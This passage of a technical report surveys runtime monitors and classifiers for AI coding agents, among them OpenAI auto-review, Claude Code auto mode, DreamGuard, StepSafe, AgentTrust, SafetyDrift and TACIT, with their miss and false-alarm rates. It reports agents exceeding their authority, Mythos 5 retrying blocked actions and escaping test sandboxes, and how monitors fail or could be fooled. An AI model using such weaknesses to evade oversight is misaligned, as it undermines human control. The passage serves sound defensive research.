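The main gap is that actions inside the sandbox run without review. If the shared drive in section 2 had been among the folders Codex was allowed to change, Codex could have deleted the archive. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

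The miss rate comes from invented cases because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The false alarm rate is also approximate, because it counts denials of requests that users had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so some of those denials may have been correct.

In auto mode, Claude Code can read, search and edit within the project without consulting a classifier, partly because version control can undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. It reasons about the action and decides again only if the first verdict is to block.

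The second stage cuts the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the miss rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

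The classifier does not receive the agent's messages, so the agent can't persuade it that an action is safe. When Anthropic added those messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions. This fits the Mythos 5 replay, in which a monitor did better without the agent's claims that its targets were simulated. But the classifier can't determine where the agent got a detail. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, for example, the agent may have found the job's ID in a search or made it up. A separate scan checks tool results for malicious instructions and warns the agent about them.

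Auto mode did much worse in a stress test, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test's 128 scenarios varied how many things an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 actions that didn't. The published rates imply that 51 of the misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows those kinds of action automatically. One such action, editing a deployment file, might affect a shared system before anyone restores the old version. The classifier missed 70% of the actions exceeding the agent's authority that did reach it. The scenarios were probably harder than everyday work, but the result suggests that 17% is too optimistic when a user's request is unclear.

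Anthropic has since improved the classifier, for example by giving it information on whether an upload's destination is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with invented attacks before and after some of these changes, and that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had hired, compared both companies' checks on 72 scenarios in which the agent reads material containing malicious instructions. Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. The Claude models resisted nearly all attacks on their own. Only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, and none succeeded with it. OpenAI has since updated auto-review.

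Anthropic built the **evaluation classifier** in August, after finding the break-ins described in section 3. It looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

Ending the task at once makes more sense in a test, which a company can repeat, than in ordinary coding, where a programmer may lose hours of work. An agent trained to be persistent may try another route after an action is blocked, as Mythos 5 often did in replays with auto mode. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in training, with changes meant to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

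Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to:

- run the tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation
- have the model try to escape from the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision, and report if it succeeds
- confirm that the task can be solved
- phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access")
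- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that goes out of scope.

The advice on wording stems from the incidents in section 3, where the prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. The guidance also recommends that testers tell the monitor what is in scope, which might help it distinguish an authorised attack from an attack on an outsider.

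### DreamGuard

A check that looks mainly at the current action can miss danger that builds up over several steps, as in the public-link example in section 1. Lin and colleagues designed DreamGuard for such cases. It keeps a numerical summary of the run that stays the same size however long the run gets. For each proposed action, DreamGuard:

1. updates the summary with what the agent has just observed
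2. predicts how the summary would change if the action went ahead
3. uses the prediction to calculate one score for immediate hazard and another for risk building up over the run
4. combines the hazard score with two running averages of the build-up score
5. blocks the action if the hazard score is too high, holds it if the combined score is too high, and otherwise lets it pass.

The combined score is:

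S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂a)(1 − w₃b)

Here h is the hazard score, a and b are the two averages, and the w's are weights. Either one strong signal or several weak ones can trigger a hold. If h, a and b are all 0.3 and the weights are 1, S is 0.66.

In training, the target for the build-up score is 1 at the first hazardous step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. To set the thresholds, the researchers take the highest score from each of a set of safe runs and choose a level that only a certain share of those scores exceed. This limits the share of safe runs that trigger a false alarm, rather than the share of actions that do.

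Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on part of SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which risk builds up gradually. They tested it on the rest and on three other sets, without adjusting the thresholds. The rates below are per run.

| Test set | Main danger | Recall | False positive rate | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | Gradual build-up of risk | 96.3% | 3.7% | 27 ms |
| AgentDojo | Malicious instructions in tool results | 76.9% | 29.4% | 34 ms |
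| Agent Security Bench | Direct and indirect attacks | 74.2% | 13.6% | 23 ms |
| ASSE-Security | Data leaks, misuse of credentials, unauthorised access | 77.2% | 9.8% | 16 ms |

The SafetyDrift result is somewhat uncertain because it appears to rest on few runs. All the detection rates reported for that set are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that DreamGuard missed one of 27 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged one of 27 safe ones. With a sample that small, its true recall could be as low as 82%. The other sets better indicate how it would do on unfamiliar work, and on AgentDojo it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of safe runs.

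Recall here includes flags raised at any point in the run. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. Its other correct flags came either at that action, when a check can still prevent it, or too late to prevent it. The published figures don't separate these two cases.

The researchers compared DreamGuard with six other guards. On SafetyDrift, TRACES, which also tracks risk over a run, had the same recall as DreamGuard but flagged a third of the safe runs. On AgentDojo, AgentDoG-1.5 caught almost as many unsafe runs as DreamGuard and flagged 19.6% of the safe ones.

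Keeping a history of the run appears essential. Without it, DreamGuard's false positive rate on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 73.7%. Without the prediction in step 2, the rate was 25.4%.

In a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, DreamGuard raised the share of 48 unsafe cases that ended safely from 19% without a guard to 73%. It lowered the share of 52 harmless tasks that the agent completed from 94% to 90%. With TS-Guard, the next best, 67% of the unsafe cases ended safely, three fewer cases than with DreamGuard, and the effect on harmless tasks was the same.

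### StepSafe

DreamGuard learns from labels on individual steps, but many other monitors are trained only on whole runs labelled safe or unsafe. Suppose a monitor correctly allows an agent's first eight steps, then misses the ninth, which sends customer records to an outsider. Training that scores only the whole run penalises all nine decisions, including the eight correct ones. Like the whole-run verdicts in section 1, such a score also doesn't reflect when the monitor intervened.

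Gu and colleagues therefore train StepSafe on decisions at individual steps. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, marked the three steps from section 1 in each unsafe run: first visible risk, violation and last chance to prevent the harm. StepSafe reads the run up to a proposed action and chooses to continue, ask a question or stop. Training compares its different answers at the same point:

advantage of an answer = its score − average score of the other answers

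Suppose the agent is about to break the policy and StepSafe gives eight answers. Two are "stop", which score +1 each, and six are "continue", which score −1 each. The advantage is +1.71 for stopping and −0.57 for continuing, so training makes stopping more likely at that step without affecting the scores of earlier decisions. Harmless steps are much more common than dangerous ones, so the researchers give each kind half the total weight.

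A monitor also has to avoid false alarms. During training, StepSafe writes rules to explain its recurring false alarms. The researchers keep a rule only if it clears at least half of the false alarms it was tested on and none of the known violations it was checked against. They also created 512 pairs of runs that are identical until one agent breaks the policy. In each pair, an alarm during the shared part would also stop the harmless run.

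They tested two sizes of StepSafe and other monitors on five benchmarks with 4,033 runs in total.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe-4B | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

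AgentDoG and ShieldAgent miss few unsafe runs because they flag most runs. StepSafe-4B outperforms StepGuard, the strongest earlier open monitor, on both measures. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol outperform StepSafe-4B on both, without special training for this task. StepSafe-4B's advantage over them is that a company can run it on its own machines.

StepSafe's timing is fairly good. In 59% of unsafe runs, the 4B version first intervened either at the last step where it could prevent the harm or one step earlier. In another 20%, it intervened at least two steps earlier, which may have interrupted legitimate work. These figures depend on the accuracy of a GPT-5.6 model, which also labelled the last step in each test run where the harm could be prevented.

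Gu and colleagues also tested whether scoring each step helps by training two monitors from the same model, one with a score for the whole run and one with their step-by-step method. With step-by-step scoring, the share of unsafe runs not stopped in time fell from 31.5% to 26.4%, but the share of safe runs interrupted rose from 26.6% to 29.9%. This supports their argument only weakly, because much of the gain may come from intervening more often.

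### Rules and chains of harmless calls

Checking an action against written rules can be much faster than having a language model check it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses 170 rules to detect dangerous operations, such as deleting system files or exposing credentials. Before applying the rules, it rewrites a shell command to reveal anything hidden by unusual quoting or encoding. It then allows the action, allows it with a warning, blocks it or holds it for review. It can also suggest a safer alternative, such as narrower file permissions.

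Yang tested the system on 300 invented actions, both on its own and with a language model, DeepSeek-V3, reviewing any action the rules did not block. A miss is a dangerous action that the check allowed, with or without a warning. A false alarm is a safe action that the check did not simply approve.

| Check | Miss rate | False alarms | Typical time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 88.4% | 0.0% | 0.05 ms |
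| AgentTrust's rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.72 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1,345 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1,461 ms |

The language model reduced misses by about 85%, but false alarms almost quadrupled. It often flagged routine commands because it lacked information about the project's policies and which servers were for testing.

The rules would probably do worse on new dangers. Yang wrote both the rules and the tests, and used the 300 actions to develop the system. On a second set of 630 actions, the miss rate was 6.4%, but Yang had added rules after seeing which of those actions the system missed. Revealing hidden commands did help on the second set, where the miss rate rose to 15.7% without that step.

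AgentTrust also looks for seven dangerous sequences made up of calls that might each seem harmless on their own. In one, an agent reads a sensitive file, encodes the contents and sends them to an outside address. The software searches the session's history for each sequence's steps in order, allowing for unrelated actions in between, and raises the risk level when enough steps match.

Turning this feature off changed none of the accuracy figures. Yang points out that the tests contained only single actions, so no sequence could form. The experiment therefore shows that the feature accounts for most of the 1.7 ms, but not whether it works. Fixed sequences also cover only dangers that someone has anticipated. DreamGuard can learn other patterns from examples, but its false alarms on unfamiliar test sets show that those patterns don't always apply to new data.

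### Time added to a run

Most of these delays seem small for one action but add up over a long run. The agent in section 1 took 360 actions in two hours. The table shows how much longer each check would make that run if it examined every action. GuardAgent and SafePred, two of the guards that Lin and colleagues compared with DreamGuard, both use language models to reason about each action.

| Check | Average or typical time per action | Time added to 360 actions |
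|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust's rules | 1.72 ms | 0.6 seconds |
| DreamGuard | 25 ms | 9 seconds |
| AgentTrust's rules with DeepSeek-V3 | 1.46 seconds | 9 minutes |
| GuardAgent | 6.3 seconds | 38 minutes |
| SafePred | 10.6 seconds | 64 minutes |

The researchers used different machines and tasks, so only the large differences are meaningful. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a time per action for its coding check, but both reduce the delay by reviewing fewer actions. At the rate in OpenAI's example, its auto-review would examine about 26 of the 360 actions. Even at five seconds each, those reviews would add only about two minutes. Anthropic's auto mode saves time by reasoning only about actions that fail a quick first check.

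StepSafe writes out its reasoning at every step, so it is probably much slower than DreamGuard. At 100 tokens a second, a 150-token answer would take 1.5 seconds, which would also add nine minutes to the run.

### Approval fatigue

Having a person confirm every action takes even longer, and people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what behaviour the study was measuring.

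Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding human approval to auto mode would have caught only six more commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Still, the difference is so large that routine approval by a tired user is unlikely to be safer.

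Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets an agent run almost anything.

People seem to pay more attention to decisions that come less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual actions. A company could therefore have people review plans and the few most serious actions, and check the rest automatically. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

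### Interrupted harmless work

How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what happens after it. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then among 10,000 actions auto mode would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. Most blocks would be mistakes, but the agent would usually need only one more attempt after each. If every block ended the task and alerted a person, as in Anthropic's evaluations, those mistakes could end 40 legitimate tasks.

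An agent that continues after a denial may, over several attempts, find a harmful action that the check misses. The limits on repeated denials reduce this risk. If an agent tried three versions of a dangerous action, and auto mode had an independent 17% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one got through would be 43%. Real attempts would not be independent, but the example shows why a limit of three may still be too high for irreversible harm. Claude Code also has "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

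### When the check itself fails

A check can crash, lose its connection or take too long to respond. Letting the agent proceed anyway keeps the work going, but its actions then run without a safety check. It also gives an attacker, or an agent determined to finish its task, a reason to make the check fail.

AgentTrust holds an action for review if its software crashes or its language model doesn't respond. But if no rule matches and nothing else looks risky, it allows the action by default, so it lets through dangers that its author didn't foresee. A company can change this default, but many more actions will then need review. Codex treats a timeout differently from a denial by telling the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe, presumably so that the agent can ask again.

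Stopping the whole run whenever a check failed would waste a lot of work. If a check failed once in every 1,000 calls, a run of 360 actions would have a 30% chance of at least one failure. Holding only the affected action and retrying the check would usually delay the run by a few seconds. During a longer outage, the software could let the agent keep reading files and making edits that are easy to undo, but hold deletions, payments and outgoing messages until the check worked again.

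## Predicting harm several steps ahead

A runtime check evaluates an action just before it happens, which leaves little time to do anything except allow or block it. A warning several steps earlier would give a person time to investigate, or software time to revoke a permission. But that early, the agent has usually done nothing wrong, and many similar runs will end harmlessly.

### Turning a run into risk levels

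*SafetyDrift* deals with leaks that develop through ordinary-looking steps. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent reads customers' emails, saves the data to a working file and sends an email containing the summary and raw customer data.

After each step, the software updates three facts about the run:

- the most sensitive data the agent has read so far (none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials)
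- the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far (reading, writing files, running code or using the network)
- whether anyone could undo what it has done (fully, partly or not at all).

The first two can only rise during a run. The three facts have 60 possible combinations, and 12 rules sort these into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, reading sensitive data makes a run mild, and reading credentials makes it elevated. If the agent has read either, sending something irrevocably over the network is a violation. In the feedback example, the run becomes mild when the agent reads the emails, stays mild when it saves the file and becomes a violation when it sends the email. A flag when the agent reads the emails would come two steps before the harm.

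The rules check which tool the agent used but not what it sent, so the run would count as a violation even if the agent had removed every personal detail from the email. The paper acknowledges that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

### The chance of eventual violation

*SafetyDrift* treats the sequence of risk levels as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current one. The researchers estimate these chances by counting how often recorded runs moved from one level to another. "Violated" is an absorbing state, which a run can enter but never leave, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

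A smaller, invented chain shows how the calculation works. It has two ordinary states, safe and elevated, and two absorbing ones, violated and finished.

| Current state | Next: safe | Next: elevated | Next: violated | Next: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Elevated | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The matrix Q contains the chances of moving between ordinary states (the first two columns of numbers), and R contains the chances of moving from an ordinary state to an absorbing one (the last two). I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The calculation has two steps:

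N = (I − Q)⁻¹

B = NR

Each entry of N is the average number of steps that a run spends in one ordinary state if it starts in another (or the same one), counting the starting step. Each entry of B is the chance that a run from a given ordinary state ends in a given absorbing state. For the example:

```
I − Q = [  0.4  −0.3 ]      N = [ 2.94  1.76 ]      B = [ 0.53  0.47 ]
        [ −0.1   0.5 ]          [ 0.59  2.35 ]          [ 0.71  0.29 ]
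```

The first row of each matrix is for a run that starts safe, and the second is for one that starts elevated. The columns of B are for the violated and finished states, in that order. A run that starts safe therefore has a 53% chance of ending in a violation, and one that starts elevated has a 71% chance. A run that starts safe spends 1.76 steps in the elevated state on average, and each of those steps has a 0.3 chance of leading to a violation, which gives the same 53% (1.76 × 0.3 = 0.53).

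The chance of a violation in the near future matters more for an early warning. Repeating the one-step calculation five times gives a 34% chance of a violation within five steps when starting from the safe state, and 62% when starting from the elevated state.

The chain in *SafetyDrift* has no "finished" state, and every risk level has some route to a violation, so the calculated chance of eventual violation is 100% from every level. *SafetyDrift* concludes that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised, but this follows from leaving out the possibility that the agent finishes its task. In the example, adding the 0.1 chance of finishing to the chance of staying in the same state would also raise the chance of eventual violation to 100%. Of the study's 357 runs, 171 ended without a violation. The paper's transition rates imply an average of about 11 to 14 steps before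 a violation, while the average run lasted only 8.3 steps. The paper recommends using the chance of violation within the expected length of a task, and its monitor uses a limited number of steps.

### What the monitor caught

The researchers gave 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories, to an agent based on Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment, and ran most of the tasks about nine times.

| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
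|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% from any level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Under 5% from any level |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 | Under 5% from any level |

The paper calls a risk level a point of no return if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85%. Only communication tasks had such points, at the mild and elevated levels. With all four task categories pooled, mild runs appeared more dangerous than critical ones (46% against 30%), because a large share of the mild runs came from communication tasks. The monitor therefore uses a separate Markov chain for each category and needs the category in advance. It flags a run when the chance of a violation in the next few steps passes a threshold. *ProbGuard* (2025), an earlier system, also uses a Markov chain and intervenes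 when the chance of staying safe falls too low.

The researchers estimated the chains from 285 runs and tested the monitor on the other 72. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs with a violation (94.7%) and 4 of the 34 without one (11.8%). The flags came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, and most came two to seven steps before. Claude Haiku, judging one step at a time, caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised both figures, to 57.9% and 47.1%.

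These results seem much less impressive when compared with a simpler rule. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, without looking at anything the agent did, would have caught 180 of the study's 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The monitor probably matches this rule because, with a threshold of 50%, it would flag data-handling runs at any risk level and never flag a technical run. The comparison with Haiku doesn't show that the Markov chain itself is better than a language model, because Haiku did not have the violation rates for each category.

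The test is also weak evidence of how well the monitor would work on new tasks, since different runs of the same task probably appeared in both the training and the test data. A company that mainly uses agents for debugging would probably get few false alarms, but the monitor would miss most of the rare violations.

### Judging from a harmless-looking beginning

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) makes prediction much harder. It contains 1,000 paired sequences of actions in five domains: academia, law and contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. GPT-5-mini wrote an ethical and an unethical way of doing each task, in 5 to 10 steps. The test removes everything from the first openly unethical step onwards, and a model has to judge from the remaining steps whether the sequence will end badly.

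In one example, a professor wants teaching assistants to grade more consistently. The professor holds a meeting, drafts a clearer marking guide, runs practice sessions and sets up a final review of all grades. In the hidden steps, the professor uses that review to raise the grades of chosen students. Only 3 of 15 models recognised the danger, and an honest professor might well take the same visible steps.

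The benchmark scores each model by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Half the sequences are unethical, so a model that flags every sequence scores 0.67. The table gives averages over the five domains. "All" means all the steps before the first openly unethical one, and "40%" means the first 40% of those steps.

| Who or what judged | F1 with all | F1 with 40% |
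|---|---|---|
| People | 0.91 | Not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | Not given |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Classifier on Llama-3.3-70B's activations | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| *Flagging everything* | *0.67* | *0.67* |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 0.59 | 0.18 |
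| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.22 | 0.04 |

GPT-5-mini may have an advantage because it wrote the sequences. Most other models' scores fall sharply when they see only the first 40% of a sequence, which is often two or three steps. They flag very little then, which may be reasonable because little has happened yet. GPT-4o did better with less information, and the paper does not explain why. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, is now well behind the best models, so newer models may do better.

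People did better than any model, although the researchers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3, and the rest agreed only moderately. People also rated how likely each sequence was to end badly, on a scale from 0 to 5. Their ratings were spread fairly evenly, while most models gave mainly extreme ratings.

Reasoning lowered the average score of all four Qwen3 models tested with and without it. In the cases they missed, the models mostly relied too much on formal procedures or judged each step on its own. But reasoning brought the likelihood ratings closer to people's. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the gap fell from 0.68 to 0.36 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.43 to 0.25 for Qwen3-30B.

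Reasoning also made Qwen3-8B less likely to raise an alarm. In the academia domain, it missed 40% of the unethical sequences with reasoning, compared with 20% without it. But if only 8% of sequences were unethical, all of its flags would be correct with reasoning, compared with 45% without it. The other four domains show the same trade-off. A model can therefore have a lower F1 on a test where half the cases are unethical and still give more useful alerts in ordinary work, where such cases are rare.

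### Why the two studies give such different results

On its own test set, the monitor in *SafetyDrift* would have an F1 of 0.92, higher than people achieved on *PreAct-Bench*, partly because the two involve different kinds of harm. A run in *SafetyDrift* becomes a violation when sensitive data and an irreversible network action come together, and the monitor can detect the agent approaching that combination. In *PreAct-Bench*, the harm depends on a hidden purpose, and the researchers rewrote the early steps to remove phrases that gave it away. The labels and the monitor's risk levels in *SafetyDrift* also come from the same 12 rules.

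The tests also differ in how much the task reveals. In *SafetyDrift*, knowing that a task involved communication was enough to predict a violation in every run. Each task in *PreAct-Bench* has both an ethical and an unethical version, so a rule based on the task alone could do no better than flagging everything. The benchmark's sequences are also written descriptions, often of what a person would do, and no agent carried them out. Real agent traces contain file names, permissions and tool results that might make a hidden purpose easier to spot.

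A monitor for accidental leaks could therefore reasonably start by tracking data and permissions, as *SafetyDrift* does. The professor's first six steps would give this method almost no information, because none of them involves a dangerous tool.

### TACIT: reading a model's internal states

A monitor can apply a classifier to a model's internal activations instead of asking the model for a verdict. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that such classifiers often detect problems earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that work on text. *Agent Safety From Within* presents one called TACIT, which passes the agent's trace through a separate open-weight model, Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, and uses that model's activations rather than the agent's. A company could therefore use it with a hosted agent whose internals only the developer can see.

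The simplest version of TACIT with Qwen3-4B works as follows:

1. The model processes the trace once, without generating any text.
2. TACIT takes the activations from layer 22 of 36, both at the last token and averaged over all tokens.
3. It rescales these numbers to a common range, which gives a list, x.
4. It calculates a score, s = σ(u · x + c).

Here u is a list of learned weights, c is a learned constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as unsafe. Training adjusts only u and c, 5,121 numbers in total, and leaves the language model unchanged. A more elaborate version combines activations from many layers.

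An experiment with 180 pairs of runs suggests why this can help. The runs in each pair had identical messages and actions, but the tool description in one lacked information, such as which field was for a password. Three guard models (models trained to label text as safe or unsafe) did no better than chance at giving the unsafe run the higher score, but a simple measurement of their activations identified it in up to 94% of pairs. The activations therefore contained relevant information that the guards' verdicts didn't reflect.

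The researchers then compared TACIT with three guards on six sets of agent runs. The scores below are macro-F1 percentages, which average the F1 for unsafe and safe runs. For the last column, the researchers trained TACIT without the set it was tested on.

| Monitor | Sets used to train TACIT | Sets new to TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
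| TACIT, one layer of Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, many layers of Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |

Most of TACIT's lead disappears on unfamiliar data. Training all of Qwen3-4B on the same examples gave 84.2, so much of the lead in the first column probably comes from the training data. TACIT takes much less compute to train, though, and scores a run in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard.

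All these tests used complete runs, so they don't show how early TACIT detects harm. The paper's only evidence on timing is two case studies. In one, a user asked an agent for a note about a budget, and the note contained an instruction to email a week of search history to an outsider. TACIT's score rose from 0.31 at the user's request to 0.98 once the agent searched for the note, before the agent retrieved the history or sent the email.

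### Alarms that come too early

The other case is the neural implant from section 1. TACIT's score was 0.81 when the patient made the request, fell to 0.63 after the agent read the patient's feedback, and rose to 0.90 when the agent changed the settings. According to *Agent Safety From Within*, the same warning signs appear in runs where the agent later refuses, which count as safe.

A threshold of 0.85 would have worked in both case studies, but only someone who had already seen the scores would know to choose it. The paper cites earlier work in which the threshold was lenient at the start of a model's reasoning and stricter later. Operators can't adjust the threshold this way if they only get a label of "safe" or "unsafe".

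*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) offers an explanation for early alarms. A classifier may detect either that an agent has met a dangerous situation or that it is going to act dangerously, and ordinary training can confuse the two. Sinha tested this on agents running on Qwen2.5-7B that encountered malicious instructions in their work. The agents obeyed the instructions in 141 runs and did not in 99.

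The results use AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen unsafe run above a randomly chosen safe one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained to separate unsafe runs from all others perfectly separated safe runs that contained an attack from safe runs that didn't (AUROC 1.00). But among the attacked runs, it was poor at predicting which agents would obey before they acted (0.67).

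Sinha then trained a classifier on attacked runs only, so that it had to learn to distinguish agents that obeyed the attack from agents that resisted it. It reached 0.85 up to two steps before the unsafe call, the earliest possible in these three-step runs. But a simple classifier based on the words in the visible text did equally well, so the improvement came from choosing better examples, and internal activations added nothing on this measure. A developer could apply the same idea to cases like the implant by training on risky requests that agents refused as well as ones they carried out.

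### False alarms when harm is rare

More than half of the runs in *SafetyDrift* contained a violation. Suppose instead that a company runs agents 100,000 times, that only 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and that the monitor's per-run detection and false positive rates stay the same.

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 11,800 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 88,100 |

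Fewer than 1% of the alerts would be correct. Checking them all at five minutes each would take almost 1,000 hours. The false positive rate would have to fall from 11.8% to about 0.1% for half the alerts to be correct.

It takes a lot of data to show that a monitor is that accurate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a formula for the smallest number of independent harmless cases, m, needed to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is no higher than α:

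m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

Limiting the false positive rate to 5% needs a test with 59 harmless cases, and limiting it to 0.1% needs about 3,000. *SafetyDrift* tested its monitor on 34. On *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5.4 caught about 69% of the unethical sequences without a false alarm, the benchmark's most promising result for rare harm. But a test of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of a few in a thousand. At a rate of 0.3%, the company would get about 300 false alarms and 69 correct ones.

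A high AUROC doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how well a monitor ranks runs, not how it performs at one strict threshold. One activation monitor that Gao tested had an AUROC of 0.92. Gao gave the agent ten attempts at each case and set the threshold to allow false alarms in no more than 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out a malicious instruction. With the limit at 10%, two other monitors had false alarm rates of 19% and 20% on new cases. Activations helped in two of Gao's other tests. In one, on high-stakes messages, adding them raised recall from 38% to 64% at the stricter setting.

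False alarms add up when a monitor rescores a run at every step, as they do with repeated plan audits, so the monitor's threshold should be based on whole runs.

Some related monitors predict task failure rather than harm. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark, with false alarms limited to 10%. Looking further ahead gave earlier warnings but sometimes caught fewer failures. Failure is also a poor stand-in for harm. In one set of customer-service tasks, the researchers found rule violations in 21 of 265 runs the benchmark counted as successes.

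### When stepping in makes things worse

Even when a prediction is accurate, responding to it can do damage if the response disrupts the agent. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On one set of questions, an agent using MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without intervention and less than 39% of the time with either kind.

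They describe the effect with a simple formula:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those that intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention could help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. About 89% failed without intervention, and intervention gave a small improvement.

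For harm, the formula needs one more number, because a data leak is usually worse than an unfinished task. Let p now be the share of harmful runs, and let k be the number of spoiled tasks that would be as bad as one harmful run. Stopping flagged runs is worthwhile if:

k × p × r > (1 − p) × d

At the *SafetyDrift* rates, with one harmful run in 1,000, k would have to be at least 125 if every correct flag prevented the harm and every false alarm ruined the task. A leak of customers' medical records probably meets that threshold, but an untidy internal email does not. With a milder response that ruined the task in only 1 in 100 false alarms, k would need to be only slightly above 1.

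### Graded responses

An early flag is therefore more useful as a reason to watch a run closely than as a reason to stop it. A company could match the response to the strength of the evidence. For the customer feedback task, it might look like this:

| What has happened | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has read customers' emails | Record full content, and have a stronger model read each new step | More computing and storage |
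| It has copied the emails to a working file | Allow messages only to colleagues until someone approves others | A delay if the task needs an outside message |
| It proposes to email the file outside the company | Hold the email while a person checks the contents | A few minutes of someone's time |

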